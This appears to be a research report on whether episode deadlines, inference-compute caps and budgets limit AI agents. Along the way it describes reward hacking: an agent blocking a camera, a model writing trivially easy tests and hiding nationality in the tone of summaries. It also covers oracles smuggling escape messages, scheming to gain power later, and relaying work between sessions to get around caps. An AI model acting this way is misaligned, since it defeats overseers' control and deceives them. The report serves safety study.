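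An agent whose episode truly ends also needs to know how much time is left, because jumping is right only on the last step. If it doesn't know, its best policy in an episode longer than one step is never to jump. Knowing the time can also lead an agent to take more risks near the end. In another of the problems, a car stuck in a queue can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash. Suppose the exit is one place ahead. With two moves left, the car should wait first and overtake only if it is still stuck, which gives it a 90% chance of getting out, compared with 88% if it overtakes first. With one move left, it should overtake, because waiting gives it only a 50% chance.

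Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. When it treated the time limit as a true ending and could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, gaining distance but falling. A version that treated the limit as an interruption trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps, so short training episodes don't by themselves produce an agent that stops early.

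*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between learning agents and their tasks, uses "termination" for the true ending of an episode and "truncation" for an interruption. In its example of a racing car, an agent whose episodes terminate after a set number of laps learns to drive for exactly that number. If the episodes are truncated at that point instead, the agent learns to drive as if the race would go on.

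Developers often have reason to choose truncation because it can improve performance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that it significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, especially those where runs often reach the time limit. The paper adds that researchers often overlook the choice or leave it undocumented. An operator who receives a trained agent may therefore be unable to find out whether it was trained to value the time after the limit.

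### A myopic agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to use a deadline to guarantee safety. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is "myopic" because it chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the room's only door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first completes the episode by giving BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. A time limit prevents any episode from lasting forever.

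The safety argument is that BoMAI can change the outside world only by influencing the operator, who can act on that influence only after leaving the room. By then the episode is over and BoMAI has received all its rewards, so money, followers or copies of itself in the outside world could not raise the score it is trying to maximize. An ordinary agent with a one-hour limit and an internet connection lacks this protection, since it could gain power in the first ten minutes and use it in the other fifty.

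Cohen and colleagues then raise a problem with their own argument. The rewards are final once the door opens, but they are also numbers in the computer's memory. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and two theories fit its experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. The reward could be whatever the operator typed, or it could be whatever the memory holds, even after someone has changed it. An agent that believed the second theory might try to persuade the operator to leave the room and set off a process that would rewrite the stored rewards.

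Their solution is to make the second theory less probable from the start. BoMAI considers a huge set of possible models of the world, each of them a small computer program, and plans with whichever is most probable given its experience. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory. During an episode, while it predicts replies and rewards, it can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ. Its starting probability is proportional to

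β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 1/2, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out about a million times less probable, other things equal. Because the room is small and sealed, a model can keep its representation of the outside world fixed during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory use isn't penalized. A model in which rewards depend on later tampering has to predict the reward during the episode, so it must use penalized memory to compute what the operator will do outside.

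The paper calls a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. It proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. It also proves that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is still learning.

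The theorems rest on strong assumptions. BoMAI's set of models must include the true one, which in practice means simulating the entire world, so nobody can run the algorithm. The theorems also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. The most important assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. Cohen and colleagues support this with data from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support because a crude rule about tampering might take up very little memory and would never make a wrong prediction as long as no tampering took place.

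The guarantee also does not specify how many episodes pass before it takes effect. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, well before it could form elaborate plans about the outside, but this is an intuition they have not proved.

Even if BoMAI works as designed, it aims to convince the operator, so its answers have to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, since an agent with no goals in the outside world leaves them time to do so. That seems too relaxed for some answers. If the operator asks for a drug and the most convincing proposal causes cancer ten years later, BoMAI has no reason to avoid that proposal, and fixing the fault afterward won't undo the harm to people who took the drug.

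### Resetting an oracle after every answer

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways to control an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper concludes that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a stricter version that answers only yes or no and is reset by its operators after every answer.

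The reset addresses a different danger from BoMAI's episodes. BoMAI remembers every earlier episode but doesn't care about later ones. Ord's oracle might care a great deal about the future, but it can't remember its earlier answers, which makes it hard to spread a message over many of them. Twenty yes/no answers can pick out one of about a million messages, but each newly reset oracle would have to work out which part of the message to send.

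Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asks whether such an oracle could still smuggle out something that would help it escape. He concludes that this may be possible in principle but that its feasibility in practice is unclear, and that much depends on whether the oracle can hide that its answers are dishonest. The questions are an obvious weak point because they can carry information from earlier episodes back to the oracle. If an engineer asks, "Given that the north pier will fail, should we close the bridge?", the oracle learns what one of its predecessors probably answered.

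### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

BoMAI is myopic by definition. Developers of real systems use learning algorithms that are supposed to ignore later episodes, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether these algorithms do. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

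| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect every time, while one that maximizes its total reward over time should cooperate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, which removes all future reward from the algorithm's objective.

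A standard algorithm passed the test and learned to defect. But when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. The selection step compares the agents' latest rewards, which are 0 for an agent that has been cooperating all along and −0.5 for one that has been defecting. It therefore copies the cooperators, although no individual agent is learning to plan ahead.

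Q-learning, another common algorithm, sometimes failed without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, the estimate for cooperating comes mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and the estimate for defecting mostly from steps that followed defection. The two estimates can end up almost equal, so the agent never settles on defecting.

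Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of the standard algorithm, though it could still reach 20% with small populations and very frequent selection. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

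These are toy environments, built to make a crossing easy to see. They show that calling a stretch of training an episode doesn't stop the training from rewarding behaviour that pays off later. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the intuitive episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation, from the incentivized episode, which is the period over which training penalizes a model for neglecting consequences. He gives language models as an example where the two differ. Training scores each predicted token, but a model also learns to compute things early that will help it predict later tokens, so treating a single token as the episode would underestimate how far ahead training pushes the model to look.

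### Training on one step at a time

Developers can also shorten the incentivized episode on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose training each action only on its own immediate reward. An agent trained on nothing else would be short-sighted, so an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. At step i, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

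r_I(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + r_A(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)),

where r_I is the immediate reward in state sᵢ and r_A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps seem sensible to the overseer in advance. Training gives it no incentive to set something up in one step and exploit it in a later one.

One test used a grid world with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and a camera watching the hole ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long training horizon, the agent learned to postpone the end of the episode by pushing one box in front of the camera. It then put both boxes in the hole, which earned nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. Under MONA, the agent put one box in the hole, as intended. At intermediate horizons, the agent was more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew.

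Two other experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this and scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

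MONA depends on the overseer judging plans, not results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, the hidden signals came back. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The researchers presented it as preparation for much stronger systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, because they could still do only limited harm.

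The experiments show that the length of the training horizon changes what a model learns, at least in two-step tasks and on a small grid. They don't show that a model trained with MONA has no long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues say only that MONA removes the training incentive for such tricks, and that a model could still pursue them for other reasons.

### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses those other reasons, examining whether an AI might perform well in training to gain power later. He puts the probability at about 25% for sophisticated, goal-directed AIs trained with standard methods. An AI that did this would need a goal that extends beyond the episode.

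His main illustration is a model that developers train to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. The goals "get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" can lead to the same behaviour in training, so both earn the same rewards. The model may end up with the longer goal because it is simpler, or because nothing in training removed it.

Carlsmith thinks goals don't have time limits by default. A model that practises solving maths problems in five minutes may simply want the problems solved, just as a student still wants to know the answer after the exam. But training doesn't directly reward longer-term goals, and it penalizes them when they interfere with the task. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century would score badly.

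Developers can test for goals that extend past the episode by offering the model a choice between a few coins now and many coins after the episode, and penalizing it for waiting. Carlsmith points out that this works only while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. A model that did understand, and that wanted coins over all time, might take the coins now to avoid being changed.

The units of a time limit also matter. If every training episode allows 100 clicks, a model might learn to finish its work within 100 clicks, whether they take a minute or a month. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch between clicks and calendar time makes goals that reach past the episode somewhat more likely, since an episode ends at a point in calendar time and the model may have no sense of calendar time when its goals form. He also expects such goals to be more likely when developers train on longer episodes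 or deliberately train models to pursue long-term results.

These arguments concern what training might produce, and Carlsmith's 25% is his own judgement, but they weaken any safety case that rests only on short training episodes. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot kept hopping far beyond the training limit, although its programmers wanted it to, and continuing to hop is much simpler than planning for the future.

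### Agents that keep notes and run on a schedule

BoMAI's episode ends when the door opens, and Ord's oracle loses its memory after each answer. Many language-model agents in use in 2026 have no clear ending, which makes all three kinds of deadline harder to apply. An agent may leave notes for its next session, summarize a long conversation and continue from the summary, or start every morning on a schedule, as Anthropic's saved deployments can.

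Like a spending cap, a shutdown deadline on each session doesn't limit the total work an agent does on a project, because the agent can read its notes at the start of each session and continue for months.

Goals often end up without deadlines even though no one decided to remove them. "Fill the cauldron by 1 pm" ends at 1 pm, but "keep the sales report up to date" has no end, and doing it well includes preparing for tomorrow. An agent with an ongoing task that saves a password today for use next week may be doing what its user wants. The same act would be alarming if the task was supposed to finish this afternoon, so an operator needs to know when the task ends to judge it.

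The training deadline depends on how developers score sessions. If they score each one separately, writing careful notes takes effort now and earns no reward, much like cooperating in Krueger and colleagues' game. If they train on projects that span several sessions, and later success raises the reward for earlier work, the incentivized episode covers the whole project. This is a sensible way to teach an agent to take good notes, but it would equally reward an agent for keeping a spare account or a rented machine in case a later session needed it.

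Developers could test for this by adapting the game to offer the agent an advantage in the next session in return for doing slightly worse in the current one. They would then compare how often it accepts when the two sessions belong to the same project and when they don't. An agent that accepts equally often in both cases is treating unrelated sessions as one long episode.

The simplest precaution for an operator is to attach the deadline to the task rather than the session. When the deadline arrives, the operator ends the current session, cancels any scheduled ones, stops the jobs the agent started and removes its notes. Notes have an advantage over the memory inside a trained model because a person can read them before deciding whether the next session should have them.

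## Whether capping inference compute caps what a language model can do

Operators cap inference compute, the computation a trained model uses on a task, mostly to control costs. A cap might also limit what the model can do. If a difficult or dangerous task requires a great deal of computation, a low enough cap should stop the model from doing it.

### Four ways to use more computation

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Extra computation at inference doesn't change the parameters, but it lets the model apply them more times to the same problem.

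A language model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer. Each step it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so it can build on the step or correct it. In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that extra inference compute can sometimes improve answers more than making the model larger. The s1 experiments of 2025 controlled how long the model reasoned. If the model was about to stop too soon, the program added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often led it to fix a mistake. If the model reached its limit, the program ended the reasoning and made it answer.

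A model can also make several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 59 give 95%. This helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a test that a computer program must pass.

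Search combines many calls to a model into one decision. Ord (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. This Go-playing system from DeepMind combines a trained network with a search procedure that calls the network thousands of times to look ahead. With search, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, who are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so a compute cap that ruled out search would have kept the system from playing at a superhuman level.

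Agents can use extra computation to take more steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

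### How success grows with the budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular ran recent models on hacking tasks with far larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. The runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

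If a model's success rate rises logarithmically with its token budget, a cap limits that rate rather weakly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Halving the cap from 50 million to 25 million would lower the success rate only to about 25%, and cutting it to 10 million would leave about 17%. The operator would have to cut the budget by 96% to bring the rate back to 5%.

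McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether other kinds of work follow the same pattern. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. The table compares the largest budget testers typically allow with the budget in the experiment.

| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
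|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

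The gains on the first two sets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software sets were small mostly because the comparison starts from the millions of tokens that testers already allow for such work. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two sets by about 25%.

McFadyen and colleagues scored a run as a success if any answer the model submitted was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. Both choices favour large budgets. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the sets.

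### Where more computation adds nothing, or does harm

All six models stopped improving on the medical questions within about 16,000 tokens, so a cap of 20,000 tokens would hardly change what they could do there. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where it gets no clear signal of success.

Extra computation can also make answers worse. On the medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a poorer one. In a 2025 study of "inverse scaling", Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. A cap would improve results on tasks like these.

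Long runs waste money for a related reason. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at increasing budgets. It started high because small budgets produced few successes, then fell, and later rose again as extra tokens went to runs in which the model had already made a fatal error. An operator who caps the budget near the lowest cost per success saves money and loses few successes, but that budget is unrelated to the one at which a model becomes dangerous.

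### The same cap with a better model

Each curve above describes one model, and the next model's curve is usually higher. A model's time horizon on hacking tasks is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 80% of the time in AISI's estimates. (The evaluation organization METR normally uses 50%.) AISI estimated that, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so the cap didn't stop progress.

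For the best models in AISI's comparison, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. That sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at 4.7 months per doubling. On these figures, making the cap 20 times tighter holds capability back by a little over a year.

The real delay may have been shorter. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend, with success rates near 100% on its longest tasks even at 2.5 million tokens. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is also an extrapolation.

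A fixed cap holds back newer models more than older ones. AISI found that the upward trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of long runs. An operator who keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens therefore gives up more with each new model, even though each new model does more under the cap than the last.

Looking for the source of the improvement, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks, especially hard ones, and on most task sets succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. Newer models also needed fewer tokens per solution on four of the six task sets in this analysis. However, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

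### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, shows how quickly the results possible on the same budget can change. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the costs.

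| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, and AISI had not deliberately left a weak route into the network. Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access.

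If AISI had capped every run at $200, more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would still have succeeded, compared with fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI released Sol in July, so the success rate at $200 rose from zero to more than half within about four months. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the comparison with Sol may slightly overstate the change.

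### Moving the computation into training

A developer can also make up for a cap on inference by using more computation in training. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves a model as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He turns this into a rule of thumb, counted in powers of ten:

effective scale = pre-training + 0.7 × inference.

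By this rule, a cap that cuts inference to a tenth lowers the effective scale by 0.7. The developer can offset this by multiplying pre-training by 10^0.7, or about 5.

That figure holds if the cap counts tokens. If it limits processing, the developer needs more, because a larger model does more processing per token. Ord explains that developers who increase pre-training efficiently split the increase evenly between more data and more parameters. A model with ten times the pre-training therefore has about three times as many parameters, and the same cap allows it only a third as many tokens. If pre-training grows by x powers of ten, the tokens under the cap fall by another x/2, and the two effects balance when

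x = 0.7 × (1 + x/2),

which gives x ≈ 1.08, or about 12 times the pre-training.

The rule is rough. Ord drew it from work published in 2021 and 2023, some of it on board games, and he notes that it describes conditions at the time. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so by this rule a developer could have offset a tenfold cut in tokens with about a year of that growth.

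Distillation moves computation into training more directly. The developer lets a model use a lot of computation to produce good answers, then trains a model to give those answers without the intermediate work. AlphaGo Zero's network learned this way, starting from random moves. It played against itself with the help of search, was trained to predict the moves the search chose, and then repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network alone had reached an Elo rating of 3,055, which is professional level. A cap that allowed no search would have limited the untrained and finished networks to the same computation per move, but the finished one would still have played like a professional.

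When Ord wrote in early 2025, it was unclear whether repeated cycles of this kind would work for language models, and he warned that progress might level off quickly. A single round is easier. In either case, the heavy computation happens before the task begins, so measurements of the compute used during the task don't include it.

### Falling prices

A cap in dollars allows more computation as computation gets cheaper. If the cost of a given result falls tenfold each year, a result that costs $1,000 today will fit under a $10 cap in two years.

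Measured price declines can be much slower. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's costs for a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), reached a similar level for about $46. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months in this test. If the price fell from $85 to $46 in that time, it fell at a rate of about 2.9 times a year. For comparison, Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model fell about fourfold a year.

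| Yearly fall in cost | Original cost of what $10 buys after two years | Time until a $168 result fits under a $10 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (assumed) | $1,000 | 1.2 years |
| 4 times (training a GPT-4-level model) | $160 | 2.0 years |
| 2.9 times (attempts at The Last Ones) | $82 | 2.7 years |

The rate of 2.9 rests on two models and one task, so it could easily be wrong by a wide margin. Prices per token can also mislead, because they compare equal amounts of text rather than equal results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, used 100 million tokens for only $1.19. In the Zero Energy test, the median cost of success fell from $429 to $168, a factor of 2.6, between one OpenAI model and its successor.

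An operator can correct for falling prices by lowering the cap. If prices fall by a factor of 2.9 a year, a $10 cap would have to drop to about $3.50 after one year to permit the same work. A cap in tokens doesn't need this correction, but better models can do more within it, just as they can within a dollar cap.

### Reasoning that leaves no tokens

Some operators cap only the length of a model's written reasoning, as the s1 experiments did. This limits what the model can do on hard problems only if it has to write out its reasoning to solve them, which is becoming less true. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI's models were better at solving problems without a written chain of thought when the base model (the version that exists after pre-training) had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text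 better. Some architecture changes also helped.

Wang and colleagues were concerned with monitoring, because a supervisor can't read reasoning that a model never writes. Their finding also weakens caps. If a model needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, a cap of 1,000 stops it from doing so. A successor that does more computation per token might solve the same problem in 800 tokens, or without writing any reasoning.

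A model can also do more processing without producing more tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times before producing each token. With four passes, it would do roughly four times as much processing per token, and a token cap would not account for the increase. A cap on processing time would, but it would not account for the gain from better pre-training.

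Caps on everything an agent reads and writes are harder to get around, because even an agent that writes little while thinking has to issue commands and read their output. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. This held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that each task requires a minimum number of tokens. AISI adds that this minimum may fall as models improve.

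### Many sessions, each within its cap

An operator who caps each session at 5 million tokens might not prevent a model from completing The Last Ones, even though no model completed it with less than 30 million, because someone can start more sessions. These might be separate attempts, or each might continue from the notes of the one before.

Separate attempts work well when a single session has some chance of success. If a cap of $168 stops about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is about 97%, assuming the runs are independent. The five runs would cost at most $840 in total, with no session exceeding its cap.

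McFadyen and colleagues tested a stricter version in which the total number of tokens stays fixed. They compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs did much better than the long run on Humanity's Last Exam (61% to 42%) but only slightly better on software repairs (70% to 67%). At smaller budgets, the long run did better on the software and mathematics tasks because each short run ended before it could get far. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split.

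Repeated attempts achieve nothing if every session is too short for the task, but a relay can still succeed because each session builds on the last one's work. McFadyen and colleagues' long runs resembled relays, because the program summarized the earlier text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. They didn't test sessions with separate caps, but a session that starts from good notes is in much the same position as a run that continues from a summary. If each 5-million-token session used a tenth of its budget to read and write notes, a 30-million-token job would take seven sessions.

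A per-session cap therefore limits a capability only if one session isn't enough to finish the task and nobody can continue it in another. Otherwise the operator needs to cap the total compute used on the task across sessions. This stops an agent or an ordinary user from relaying work between sessions, but not someone who opens several accounts or splits the task into pieces that look unrelated.

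### Inference and the rules on training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training compute to identify models that need extra oversight, and the 2023 US executive order on AI used 10²⁶. Ord argues that inference scaling could undermine this approach. A developer might train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, and then give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. By his rule of thumb, it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 powers of ten), which is above both.

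Ord noted in early 2025 that most methods for using more inference stopped helping long before such large multiples. He expected developers to keep raising that limit, and AISI's later results suggest they have.

Adding inference to the thresholds would not be simple. Ord points out that training thresholds identify dangerous models, and that developers can tell before release whether a model meets them. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model could be covered for some tasks but not others. He considers a lower training threshold for models that can make good use of long inference, but admits that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but should be combined with rules on inference.

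A limit on inference compute doesn't restrict what a model learned in training, and a model can still gain capability at the time of use if only training compute is limited. A regulator who limited only one kind of compute would give developers a reason to move their computation to the other.

### What a cap achieves for a fixed model

A cap on inference compute restricts what a model can do on long tasks if the model doesn't change and the operator can enforce a total. AISI's figures suggest that a model with a time horizon of 14 hours on a budget of 50 million tokens has a horizon of about 2 hours on 2.5 million. The model will sometimes complete longer tasks under the cap, but less reliably. The cap barely affects short tasks, and some harmful actions take very little computation.

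The effect of a cap depends on how success rises with compute, so operators have to measure it. A test with a smaller budget than real users will have understates what they can get the model to do. AISI therefore tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more compute no longer lets a model complete new tasks. An operator could test at the intended cap and well above it. If success rises steeply between the two, the cap is limiting the model, and a user who gets around it will gain a lot. The operator would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because a cap that kept GPT-5.6 Sol out of a network might not keep out its successor.

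A cap on an operator's total computation also forces a choice between running more tasks and using more computation on each. An operator limited to five billion tokens a day can run 2,000 tasks at 2.5 million tokens each or 100 tasks at 50 million. According to Ord, if a new model's abilities depend on using 100 times as much inference, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. Abilities acquired in training don't limit the number of copies in this way, because every copy has them without extra inference.

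An operator can cap inference compute only if it controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can set their own budget. They would still have to pay for the computation, so Ord expects models that rely on heavy inference to be less useful to thieves than models that learned the same abilities in training.

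## Whether a budget bounds outcomes or only the process

An operator who caps an agent's tokens usually cares about the harm the agent could do, which a token count doesn't measure. Limiting a system's resource use also limits that harm under certain conditions, which a few short proofs identify.

### Limits that follow from counting

Suppose an agent may take at most N actions, and each action has at most a probability p of causing a disaster, whatever happened earlier in the run. Let Dᵢ be the event that action i causes one. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

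P(D₁ or D₂ or … or D_N) ≤ P(D₁) + P(D₂) + … + P(D_N) ≤ Np.

If each action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster and the cap is 1,000 actions, the run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. This holds even if the actions aren't independent, and halving the cap halves the bound. But the bound covers only one run. An operator who starts 1,000 such runs a day could see one disaster a day on average.

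Another version needs no probabilities. If each action can do at most H dollars of harm, and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, then N actions can do at most NH dollars.

A token budget also limits how many candidate answers a model can produce in best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n answers from the model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. At 4,000 tokens per answer, a cap of 4 million tokens allows 1,000 answers. The program can return a bad answer only if at least one of the n samples is bad, so by the same argument the chance is at most np, where p is the chance that a single sample is bad. Choosing the best of 1,000 therefore makes a bad answer at most 1,000 times as likely as in a single sample, however badly the scoring works.

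Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers have the same score. Let F be the chance that one sample scores no higher than answer y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. The program returns y with probability

Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹) ≤ n(F − G).

F − G is the chance of getting y in one sample, and the long bracket has n terms, none larger than 1. The risk approaches the bound only when all the terms are close to 1, which requires the score to rank the bad answer, y, near the top.

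Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has a similar guarantee. It samples from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, dividing the trusted probability of each action in that fraction by q and giving every other action probability zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that sampling from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution.

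The two bounds are equal when n = 1/q. The table uses n = 1,000, q = 0.1% and a disastrous answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single sample.

| Where the score ranks the disastrous answer | Best of 1,000 | Quantilizer, top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In the middle of the top 0.1% | 1 in 1,650 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Just below the top 0.1% | 1 in 2,700 | Never |
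| At the edge of the top 1% | 1 in 23 million | Never |

Developers often use a looser limit, which keeps a new policy close to a trusted one on average. They measure the distance by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy's outputs are under it than under the trusted policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 1,000, the bound is about 5.9.

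The converse doesn't hold, because a KL divergence of 5.9 doesn't guarantee a 1 in 1,000 limit. A policy that caused the one-in-a-million disaster 48% of the time, and otherwise behaved just like the trusted policy, would also have a KL divergence of about 5.9. An operator who wants the stronger guarantee has to limit how much likelier each output can become than it is under the trusted policy.

### What a capable planner does to the conditions

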